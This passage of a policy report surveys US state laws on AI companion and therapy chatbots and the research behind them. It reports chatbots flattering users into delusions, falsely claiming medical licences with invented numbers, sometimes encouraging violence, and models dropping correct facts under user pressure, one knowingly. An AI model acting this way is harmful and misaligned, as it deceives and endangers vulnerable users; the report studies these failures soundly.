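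The objection that the terms are vague is strongest for flattery. Suppose a 13-year-old shares a clumsy poem and the chatbot calls it wonderful. Washington's law covers the reply only if the praise is excessive and designed to foster attachment or prolong use. Connecticut's covers it only if the praise is excessive and part of a technique intended to keep the child talking. California's test is whether the praise is "disproportionate to the context". New York bars flattery and sycophancy with no such qualification and defines neither word.

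A kind teacher might well have said the same thing about the poem. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious operator will probably respond by making its chatbot flat and noncommittal with children.

Ambrose goes further and lists "scapegoat sycophancy" among the things policymakers should not do. That seems too dismissive. If a teenager says nobody would miss him, a chatbot that agrees is being sycophantic, and its reply could be fatal. It is hard to write a rule that covers this reply but not the poem. Washington's and California's wording comes closer than New York's. New York's attorney general could narrow that state's terms by regulation, but there is little time to do so because the law is due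 to take effect about two months after its signing.

The other main objection is that teenagers will lose something useful. The Business Council argued that poorer students who use AI in place of a private tutor would suffer most if companies withdrew or restricted their products. Even Washington's legislature found that companions may offer "accessible emotional support". Most of the young people in RAND's survey who had asked a chatbot for advice had told nobody, so for some of them the alternative may be no help.

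How much they would lose depends on what was helping them. The strict laws take away fairly little of the advice. A 15-year-old in New York can still ask a chatbot how to make up with a friend, and it can still respond to the feelings she describes. But if what helped her was feeling known, she loses most of that, because she has to explain herself again in every session to a chatbot that is not allowed to express an opinion.

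There is little evidence that children benefit from that sense of being known. Those young people may have rated the advice highly partly because it flattered them, and the Replika trial found no overall effect on loneliness. Romance, making children feel guilty for saying goodbye, and encouraging secrecy have no comparable benefit to weigh against their risks, so the case for barring them is strong. Memory and opinions are different because a tutor needs both. California switches memory off by default and lets a parent restore it, which seems to suit the uncertainty about benefits better than New York's ban does, at least for children whose parents are paying attention.

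## Bans and limits on AI therapy

Companion laws allow chatbots to give people emotional support but regulate how they do it. Laws on AI therapy build on the licensing rules that every state already has for therapists. To get a licence, a psychologist or counsellor must earn a degree, complete supervised practice and pass an exam, and a state board can later revoke the licence. Someone without a licence may not treat patients or use a protected title such as "psychologist". No chatbot can hold a licence, so a legislature can restrict AI therapy largely by confirming that the licensing rules apply to software. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) attributes most of that year's bans to this licensing power.

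Licensing works for people partly because it is usually obvious when someone is acting as a therapist. It is less obvious when a chatbot is doing so. A friend, a self-help book and a psychologist might all suggest the same breathing exercise, and a chatbot can sound like each of them within a few minutes.

### The bans in Illinois and Nevada

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 1 August 2025, and it took effect immediately. It defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". The word "improve" makes the definition very broad, and read literally, it could include a yoga class.

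The act also limits what therapists may do with AI. They may not let it:

- make therapeutic decisions on its own
- communicate with clients in a therapeutic way, which includes offering empathy or reassurance to someone in distress
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, session notes, referrals and the analysis of anonymised data, as long as they take full responsibility for the results. If the software works from a recording or transcript of a session, the client must first receive a written explanation and give consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

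The ban on detecting mental states has no exception for a therapist who checks the output. It apparently prohibits a clinic from running software over its session notes to look for signs of suicide risk, even if a psychologist reads every alert. This is odd, because laws on AI companions require operators to look for the same signs.

The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials. Peer support means help from "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or addiction, which rules out a chatbot. An app is more likely to qualify for the self-help exemption, which covers publicly available materials and educational resources that "do not purport to offer therapy". It is unclear whether a chatbot that responds to users counts as "materials". The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

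Nevada's governor had signed a similar ban two months earlier, on 5 June 2025. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. A company also may not state or imply that its system can provide such care, or call it a therapist, counsellor or psychiatrist. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation.

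Nevada's self-help exemption protects advertisements and statements about self-help products that do not claim to offer professional care, but it does not mention the ban on systems programmed to provide that care. An app that takes users through a course of treatment for depression could therefore break the law even if its maker calls it self-care. Nevada also gives therapists less freedom to use AI than Illinois does. They may use it only for administrative tasks, and they must check any billing records or session notes it generates.

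The law bars AI from doing the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists or social workers in public schools. Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI*, takes this to mean that staff cannot give AI a pupil's words and ask whether the pupil is in crisis. But the law is less absolute than that, because it requires the state's Department of Education to write a policy on how staff may use AI while counselling pupils, and it lets staff follow that policy. The policy must include a way to examine whether the tools are accurate and effective. A school could perhaps use a screening tool that the policy allows, but not in place of a counsellor.

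### Utah's conditions

Utah allows mental health chatbots to operate under certain conditions. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, require the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI before the user first accesses it, whenever the user asks, and at the start of a conversation if the user has been away for seven days. A daily user who never asks may therefore see the notice only once.

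The privacy rules are stricter and bar a supplier from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information or anything they type. The supplier may pass health information to a contractor that helps run the chatbot if both companies follow the federal privacy rules for clinics and insurers, which often do not cover consumer apps. Read literally, this exception does not apply to messages unrelated to health. That would be a problem for a small company that rents its model and has to send every message to the model's developer, though the legislature probably did not intend this.

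A supplier must clearly label any advertisement in a conversation and may not use what someone types to choose or tailor it. However, the supplier may use a message to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself, so it could legally offer the paid version after a user mentions having a terrible week. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation.

Utah also gives suppliers a defence against civil or administrative claims of practising therapy without a licence if they can show that they wrote, filed and followed a detailed safety policy. The policy must describe, among other things, how licensed therapists take part in developing the chatbot and how the supplier tests that it poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed therapist. Although this standard is demanding on paper, the supplier designs the tests, and the law does not require the state to check the results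 before the chatbot goes on sale.

### The laws of 2026

At least five more states passed therapy laws in 2026. The table sets them beside the three from 2025.

| State | Signed; in force | Bans offering AI therapy to the public? | Other main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, HB 452 | March 2025; 7 May 2025 | No | Disclosure, privacy and advertising |
| Nevada, AB 406 | 5 June 2025; 1 July 2025 | Yes, if specifically programmed for it | No claims to provide care; limits for therapists and schools |
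| Illinois, HB 1806 | 1 August 2025; same day | Yes | Limits on therapists' own use |
| Tennessee, SB 1580 | 1 April 2026; 1 July 2026 | No | AI may not pose as a qualified mental health professional |
| Maine, LD 2082 | 13 April 2026; 29 July 2026 | Yes, except for approved research and some federally authorised uses | Limits on therapists' own use |
| Colorado, HB 26-1195 | 3 June 2026; 12 August 2026 | No | Limits on therapists' own use; no claims to provide therapy |
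| Vermont | 17 June 2026; same day | Yes, except in approved studies | Professionals must review and approve AI's work first |
| Rhode Island | 22 June 2026; 1 January 2027 | Yes | Limits on therapists' own use |

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists every state in the table except Utah. The word "ban" is inaccurate for two of the seven. According to Becker's Behavioral Health, Tennessee's law prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI that claims to be a qualified professional. A chatbot that talks people through depression without claiming a qualification appears to be legal there.

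Colorado's listing may come from an earlier draft. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1195* would have barred anyone from offering psychotherapy to the public unless a regulated professional provided it. The signed act, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195*, has no such ban. Most of it governs therapists, who may let AI hold a therapeutic conversation with a client only while they take part in real time, and reading the transcript afterwards is not enough.

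The Colorado act bars companies from using any wording in advertising, in the interface or in the chatbot's replies that implies the service comes from a licensed therapist or is equivalent to one. They also may not suggest that therapist–client confidentiality protects a user's data. This rule is useful because people tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a therapist, and the operator does not owe them a therapist's duty of confidentiality.

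The other counts differ for similar reasons. Tobey and colleagues' list of eight states includes Utah, which regulates these chatbots without banning them, and leaves out Colorado. It also includes Delaware, which is on neither Becker's list, so its inclusion is doubtful. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* counts Idaho, which bars chatbots from claiming to be qualified mental health professionals. That rule is probably part of Idaho's companion law. Nebraska's companion law has a similar provision, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*.

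Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that Missouri's legislature also sent its governor a bill with an AI therapy ban, SB 1019. But Missouri is not on Ruder's November list, which leaves five states that clearly ban offering AI therapy: Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont.

The newer bans allow more research than Illinois's does. Vermont's ban covers services offered to the public "through the use of artificial intelligence" but exempts studies approved by an institutional review board or privacy board, according to DHInsights. Maine has a comparable exception. It also exempts uses authorised by the US Department of Health and Human Services or the federal agency for Medicare and Medicaid, according to Orrick. A developer in Maine therefore has a lawful way to test a product and, in principle, to bring it to market.

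Colorado has also considered a bill, HB26-1139, that would stop health insurers and the state's public insurance programmes from paying for psychotherapy that an AI system conducts directly with a client. The state Senate passed it on 11 May 2026, according to the legislative tracker Bill Sponsor (2026). The bill would not stop anyone from using a chatbot, but it would remove much of the reason to develop one to a clinical standard.

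### Ash, Earkick and ChatGPT

The Associated Press reported in Newsday in September 2025 that Ash, an app its maker presented as AI therapy, had responded to the Illinois ban by blocking users in the state. Anyone who downloaded it there saw a message urging them to email their legislators about "misguided legislation".

Earkick, whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, stayed in Illinois and changed its wording. The company at first avoided calling the panda a therapist, but adopted the word after users began using it in reviews, so that the app would appear in searches. In September 2025 it dropped the medical language again, changing its description from "Your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Chief executive Karin Andrea Stephan called the Illinois law "very muddy" and said the app did not diagnose anyone. Reports mention changes to the app's description but none to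 the chatbot's conversations.

In Illinois, Earkick's new wording may be enough to qualify for the self-help exemption, which depends on what a product purports to offer. Nevada is riskier for Earkick because a regulator there could consider what the company programmed the chatbot to do, not just what its website says. Colorado's act is the most explicit, exempting many wellness tools, including journaling, mood monitoring, coaching and "therapeutic homework", if they do not diagnose or treat a disorder and clearly disclose that they are not a substitute for clinical care.

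General-purpose assistants are the larger gap in these laws. The Next Web reports that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information, and that the patient safety organisation ECRI ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026. But OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as therapy, and nobody has "specifically programmed" it for that purpose, as Nevada's law puts it. In Illinois, the company could argue that it offers a general tool and that users choose the subject.

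The company behind Ash complained in a message to users that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm". The complaint is largely right, though the company had an obvious interest in making it. Someone in Chicago who loses access to Ash can open ChatGPT and type the same words. Rules on labels don't address the quality of the advice, but they still have some value, because a person who searches an app store for a therapist is probably looking for treatment and may trust whatever appears under that name.

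### The FDA's position

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relies heavily on what a company claims. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disorder, and the maker may need the agency's authorisation before selling it. The FDA generally leaves low-risk general wellness products alone. A company that calls its chatbot self-care can therefore reduce its exposure to both state licensing law and FDA regulation.

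The FDA consulted an outside advisory committee about generative AI devices for mental health on 6 November 2025. At that point it had not authorised any. The committee can only advise, and the FDA does not appear to have issued rules specific to AI mental health chatbots since.

Woebot, one of the best-known mental health chatbots, closed its consumer app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Woebot had relied mostly on replies that its staff wrote in advance, which are much easier to check than a language model's. If the company still found the process too hard, developers of generative chatbots have good reason to label their products as wellness tools instead.

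Some state laws refer to the FDA, though Colorado's does so strangely. It exempts technology that the FDA has authorised, or has chosen not to regulate actively, for uses that include delivering "behavioral health interventions", but only if the technology "does not diagnose or treat mental health disorders". A chatbot authorised as a treatment for depression would seem to fail that condition. To qualify, its maker would have to describe it in Colorado more modestly than the FDA's decision did. Maine's exception has no obvious problem of this kind. FDA authorisation would presumably count there, since the FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services.

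### What the trials found

The main evidence that a generative chatbot can treat people comes from Therabot. A team at Dartmouth developed it, trained it on written examples of good therapeutic replies, and published the results of a randomised trial in March 2025. Newsday describes the trial as the first known of its kind.

The trial enrolled 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points among users with depression and by 4.2 points among comparable people on the waiting list. For anxiety, the falls were 3.2 and 1.1 points. Users rated their relationship with Therabot about as highly as people usually rate one with a therapist.

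These are large effects for software, but a waiting list is a weak comparison. People on it know they are getting no treatment, so almost any attentive treatment tends to look effective by comparison. The trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist, so it cannot show that the chatbot meets Utah's "no greater risk" standard.

A member of the team also monitored every interaction and stepped in if a reply was harmful or strayed from the evidence. The trial therefore did not test the kind of unsupervised chatbot that most people download. It was also too small to find rare harms. If an unsupervised chatbot seriously harmed one user in every 1,000, a trial with 106 users would have about a 90% chance of including no such case.

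Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist whose lab leads the research, called for larger studies and said the field should proceed with "much greater caution". He also worried about strict bans, noting that Illinois gave developers no clear way to show that an app was safe and effective.

An earlier trial of Woebot provides modest evidence that simpler chatbots can help. In 2017 its developers assigned 70 students and other young adults to either two weeks with Woebot or an e-book about depression, and depression symptoms fell more in the Woebot group. The book is a fairer comparison than a waiting list, but two weeks is short, and the company's founder was one of the researchers. Woebot's replies were also prewritten, so the trial provides little evidence about language models that compose their own.

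### Unsafe replies and the shortage of therapists

The results are much worse for chatbots not built or supervised as treatment. Researchers at Brown University found in October 2025 that chatbots regularly broke the ethical standards of counselling, PhillyVoice reported. The chatbots created a false sense of empathy, reinforced users' false beliefs and recommended the same remedies to everyone. In the Singapore-led tests of simulated suicidal users, Character.AI's therapist character did even worse than its bully character.

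These findings are compatible with the Therabot trial's, because the products have little in common beyond a language model. Many commercial apps just agree with users, even when a therapist would challenge their thinking to help them. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the Associated Press that chatbots grounded in science, developed with experts and monitored by humans could help people before they reached a crisis, but that such chatbots were not currently on the commercial market.

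Wright also pointed to the national shortage of mental health providers, the high cost of care and uneven access for people with insurance, which together form the main argument against the bans. Jacobson said the status quo could not be the answer because the traditional system was "really failing folks". *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, argues that Nevada's law could prematurely deny residents a new treatment.

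Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills through the National Association of Social Workers, rejected using chatbots to make up for a shortage of mental health workers. He said that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, but that offering a bot to people with serious problems or suicidal thoughts was "such a privileged position". He presumably meant that people who suggest this can usually get a human therapist for themselves. His objection is fair if chatbots are a poor substitute, as most products on sale probably are.

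Therapists also have an economic interest in the outcome. IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the state licensing department's announcement of the law, cited patient safety but also said the law would protect "the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". This interest does not make the safety argument wrong, but it is a reason to want a ban that can be loosened or lifted if good evidence supports doing so. The Illinois act does not provide for this.

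The case for a ban depends on what people do when they lose access to a banned app. If they went to a therapist, the ban would clearly protect them. Many will probably turn to a general-purpose assistant or to nobody, since in RAND's survey about as many young people had asked a chatbot for emotional advice as had seen a counsellor. A ban that removes the purpose-built app Ash but leaves ChatGPT may do little for safety, and it could do harm if Ash is the better of the two. No published comparison seems to establish which is better.

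On this evidence, Maine's approach looks more sensible than Illinois's. It stops unproven products from being sold as therapy, lets researchers test better ones and allows patients to use a chatbot that has federal authorisation. But if the FDA's process is too expensive for anyone to finish, there may be no such chatbot for years. Utah avoids that problem by letting products operate now, but it relies on suppliers to test their own products. An independent check of those tests would make Utah's defence much more convincing.

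### Chatbots that claim a licence

A false claim to be a licensed therapist is easier to judge than the quality of therapy. In April 2025, a reporter for the technology news site 404 Media asked a therapist character on Meta's AI Studio about its credentials. The character claimed to have a doctorate and more than ten years' experience, gave a licence number, and offered to explain how to verify it. Most of the other therapy characters the reporter pressed gave similar answers.

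Pennsylvania had no AI therapy law when it sued Character.AI on 1 May 2026 over a chatbot character presented as a psychiatrist. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". He chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told it he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated.

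The character, Emilie, mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When the investigator asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it replied that this was within its remit as a doctor. It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to be registered in Britain. When asked about Pennsylvania, it answered, "I actually am licensed in PA", and gave an invalid medical licence number. Emilie had about 45,500 user interactions by mid-April, though one user could account for several of them.

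The state relies on its Medical Practice Act, under which no one without a licence may practise medicine or "attempt to offer to practice" it. The state does not have to show that Emilie harmed anybody. It wants the court to order the company to stop its characters from practising medicine.

Character.AI points to disclaimers that tell users to treat everything its characters say as fiction and not to rely on them for professional advice (Levy, 2026, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI after its chatbot allegedly told a state investigator*). According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues that a user who knows an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

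That argument would be stronger in a fraud suit, where a victim usually has to show reliance. A violation of Pennsylvania's law depends on what someone offers to do. The company has a point about fiction, since an actor who plays a psychiatrist is not practising medicine. The best answer is probably that the investigator described his own symptoms and the character offered to assess them. A disclaimer at the edge of the screen is also less effective when the character supplies a licence number on request.

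Lopopolo reports that the company's response was due by 1 September. The company entered bankruptcy in October, apparently before any ruling. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case raising concerns about the private conversations the company holds, including those with characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors.

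Chatbots on other companion apps have also claimed to be licensed doctors. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that the news organisation Spotlight PA tested ten popular companion and role-play chatbots. A reporter chose or created a doctor character, described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites (Janitor, Kindroid, Nomi, Replika and Talkie) claimed to have a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave a false licence number. On Talkie, "Dr. Jenna" gave the number 12345. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same conditions.

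The test was small, and the reporter sometimes had to press the chatbots. Replika's character first said that it could not give medical advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. Users who give a chatbot that instruction are unlikely to believe its answer, but those who find Dr. Jenna ready-made, with more than 37,000 "connectors" on its profile, have less reason to doubt it.

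Kindroid told Spotlight PA that its model produces "plausible-sounding output that matches the role" and cannot look up the state's registry. This accurately explains the false licence number, but it is a weak defence. The general-purpose assistants run on the same kind of technology and did not claim to be licensed, so an operator can evidently prevent such claims in ordinary use. Banning false licence claims also takes nothing useful away from users, unlike banning therapy.

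California addressed such claims directly in AB 489, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The state already barred people from using protected professional titles without a licence. AB 489 lets the licensing boards enforce those bans against companies that develop or deploy AI. It also prohibits wording in a chatbot's advertising or functions that implies a licensed human is providing the care. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so penalties for a popular chatbot character could add up quickly.

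Nevada's rule on titles may be harder to apply to a character like Emilie because it covers statements that a company "knowingly" causes or programs its system to make. Character.AI could argue that a user wrote the character and the model generated the fake licence. Colorado's rule covers the chatbot's outputs without mentioning knowledge. New York's Senate passed a bill, S7263A, on 26 May 2026. According to Dechert, operators could not escape liability under the bill by telling users that they were talking to a chatbot.

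Rules on professional titles do little for someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot that never claimed to be licensed. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes a lawsuit that alleges ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health problems. If the claim succeeds based on the advice alone, a general-purpose assistant could face the same licensing rules as an app marketed as a therapist.

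## Dependence, flattery and delusion over long conversations

Three harms build up over weeks, unlike a false licence claim, and they affect adults as well as children. The user comes to depend on the chatbot, its flattery confirms a false belief, or its safeguards weaken as the conversation grows. State rules on manipulative chatbots mostly protect minors, so adults have little legal protection against them.

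### How dependence builds

Dependence probably starts with convenience. A chatbot answers at three in the morning and the user doesn't have to support it in return, so someone who is upset may try it before ringing a friend. If it remembers earlier conversations, the user doesn't have to explain the background again. Its constantly warm replies can make talking to people seem like hard work. Time spent with the chatbot may replace time with other people, and the resulting loneliness gives the user a reason to go back to it.

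Users can also find it hard to leave a companion. Knox and colleagues point out that the relationship has no natural end, because the companion never moves away or dies. Some Replika users say they feel guilty about "abandoning" their companion by deleting the account, and a companion that pleads with them to stay makes the guilt worse. Knox and colleagues offer this account as a hypothesis, and trials have tested only parts of it.

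*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. They varied whether it communicated by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither the mode of communication nor the type of conversation significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The first version of the paper, dated March 2025, reported differences between voice and text that the revised version no longer claims.

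People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse. This is a correlation, and lonely people may chat more. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether using one is worse than using none.

No published randomised trial seems to have lasted longer than four weeks, but later trials have tested particular chatbot features separately. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions "relationship-seeking". These versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. Other versions were cold and formal.

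In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. But people with a warm version reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and their wish for future AI companionship was higher by a similar amount. Overall, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. Warmth produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters. These cases are patterns in questionnaire answers, not diagnoses. The warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

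Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and the most effusive version put people off, so a rule aimed only at extreme behaviour could miss the versions that create the most attachment. Memory of earlier conversations had mostly no effect. This weakens the case for New York's and California's restrictions on memory for children, although ten minutes a day for a month is a weak test of what memory does over years.

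### Loneliness and time with other people

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that chatbots can displace human contact. In the experiment, 625 American ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with software blocking more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small difference that was still present two weeks after the experiment. That group also saw more people in person, but their emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change significantly.

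About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and some reported asking friends or colleagues for help when they went without it. Participants knew which group they were in, and all had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the result may not apply to people who could not bear to stop. Still, the result suggests that a law limited to companion apps would miss some of AI's effect on social life.

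Flattery seems to work differently. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with the flattering chatbot spent as much time with other people as those with the neutral one, but found that time slightly less satisfying (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a flattering chatbot expected that making a friend or relative understand them would take more effort.

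Longer studies follow people who choose their own level of use, so they are less able to separate cause from effect. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily engaged reported less in-person contact and lower wellbeing. The links were weak, and the researchers measured contact and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness could have led people to see others less.

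Another year-long study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. More chatbot use predicted more loneliness when the researchers used a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. Because the finding depends so much on the choice of questionnaire, it is weak support for limiting adults' use.

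Average results may understate the risk to some users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions.

Companions can also help. In short experiments, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that companions relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In the Mental Health UK survey that Peart and colleagues cite, 66% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health found them beneficial. These results fit the longer studies if the comfort is real but brief. Kirk and colleagues found that warm versions improved people's mood after a conversation, but that this benefit shrank over the month.

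### From flattery to delusion

Training chatbots on user approval favours replies that please people in the moment. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which eleven widely used models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, even when users described deceiving others.

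Agreement of this kind can strengthen a delusion in stages:

1. The user suggests an unusual idea, perhaps half seriously.
2. The chatbot restates the idea more impressively and says that it matters.
3. The user treats this as an independent opinion and becomes more confident.
4. The user puts the idea more strongly, and the chatbot, which builds on the conversation so far, agrees more strongly too.
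5. When friends object, the chatbot helps the user to explain their objections away.

A flattering chatbot can lead even a user who reasons well into delusion, as the title of *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) indicates. An ideal Bayesian is someone who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his theory of physics is right, and believes that a chatbot is twice as likely to endorse a correct theory as a wrong one. Each endorsement then doubles his odds, which start at 1 to 9. After five endorsements he is 78% confident, and after ten, 99%. But if the chatbot endorses every theory, its endorsements are not evidence, and he should still be at 10%. His only mistake is his belief about the chatbot. Even a chatbot that stated only facts could mislead him by mentioning just the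 ones that support his theory.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of real cases, covering 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The chatbots gave grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages.

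The chatbot responded particularly badly to the 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts, discouraging violence in only 16.7% of cases. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 33.3% and 17%. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then take revenge with her beside him.

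All 19 people were in the study because something had gone wrong, and there was no comparison group. The logs show how chatbots took part in delusions, but not how often this happens or whether the same people would have become ill anyway. Clinical evidence has a similar limit. Moore and colleagues describe a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, and a separate report on one patient. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling. The paper also counts at least 14 deaths linked to serious cases.

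Peart and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users, or 700 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Many of them would presumably have had these symptoms without ChatGPT. Flattery probably worsens some delusions, but it is much less certain whether it starts them.

### Current models under pressure

Newer models still give in to persistent users. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who keeps arguing for up to 25 turns. The conversations started from 100 questions that assumed a false fact and 100 that assumed a stereotype. The table shows how often each commercial model either ended up asserting the false fact or stereotype, or failed to state the correct position at the start.

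| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Little of this is due to ignorance, because the four models stated the correct fact at the start in all but 2–8% of cases. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek's model correctly explained that they detect metal, but agreed with the user at turn 12, even though its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie. Of the simulated users' tactics, emotional appeals were the most closely associated with models weakening their positions.

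Claude Sonnet 5 graded all the conversations, including its own, though a human who checked 100 replies agreed with 88% of its verdicts. The simulated user was also more stubborn than most real people. But someone with a delusion may be just as stubborn, so the test is more relevant to them than to the average user.

### Why safeguards weaken

A language model writes each reply by continuing the text it has been given. The operator's instructions make up much of that text at first, but after hundreds of messages nearly all of it is the conversation. A model that has played an adoring partner or an awed research assistant for a week tends to carry on in the same way. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text, so the operator may have to cut or summarise a long history and could lose a remark that should have caused concern.

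There is some direct evidence that safeguards weaken over long conversations. Peart and colleagues describe a study that inserted suicidal statements into real therapy transcripts after 0 to 200 turns. Models flagged the statements less reliably the later they appeared. In Moore and colleagues' logs, romantic messages and claims of sentience were much more common in long conversations. This could be because safeguards weakened or because such messages kept people talking.

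The SPINE totals count every failure so far, so they cannot fall as conversations go on, and a rising total does not by itself show that a model's resistance is weakening. Of the 75 false-fact conversations that GPT-5.6 Terra had not failed by turn 5, it failed 20 in the next five turns. Of the 42 it had not failed by turn 20, it failed only 7 in the last five. Its resistance did not clearly weaken with length, though the questions that lasted that long may have been the ones where it found it easiest to hold to the correct answer. The test does show that a long conversation gives a model many more chances to fail, which is reason enough for regulators not to rely on short tests.

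### What US law offers adults

Suppose a 45-year-old engineer talks to a chatbot for four hours every night and has become convinced that it is conscious and has helped him discover a new law of physics. He has never mentioned suicide, and the operator has confirmed that he is an adult. If New York's 2025 law covers the chatbot, he gets a notice every three hours that it is not human, which he already knows. No state's companion law appears to prohibit the chatbot from telling him that he is a genius.

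His case is probably more typical than one that triggers a crisis protocol. In Moore and colleagues' logs, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, but only 69 messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. A dependent user may never write anything alarming. The four participants who gave their details were between 30 and 55, so rules for minors would not have protected them either.

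A few provisions do reach adults, mostly at the edges:

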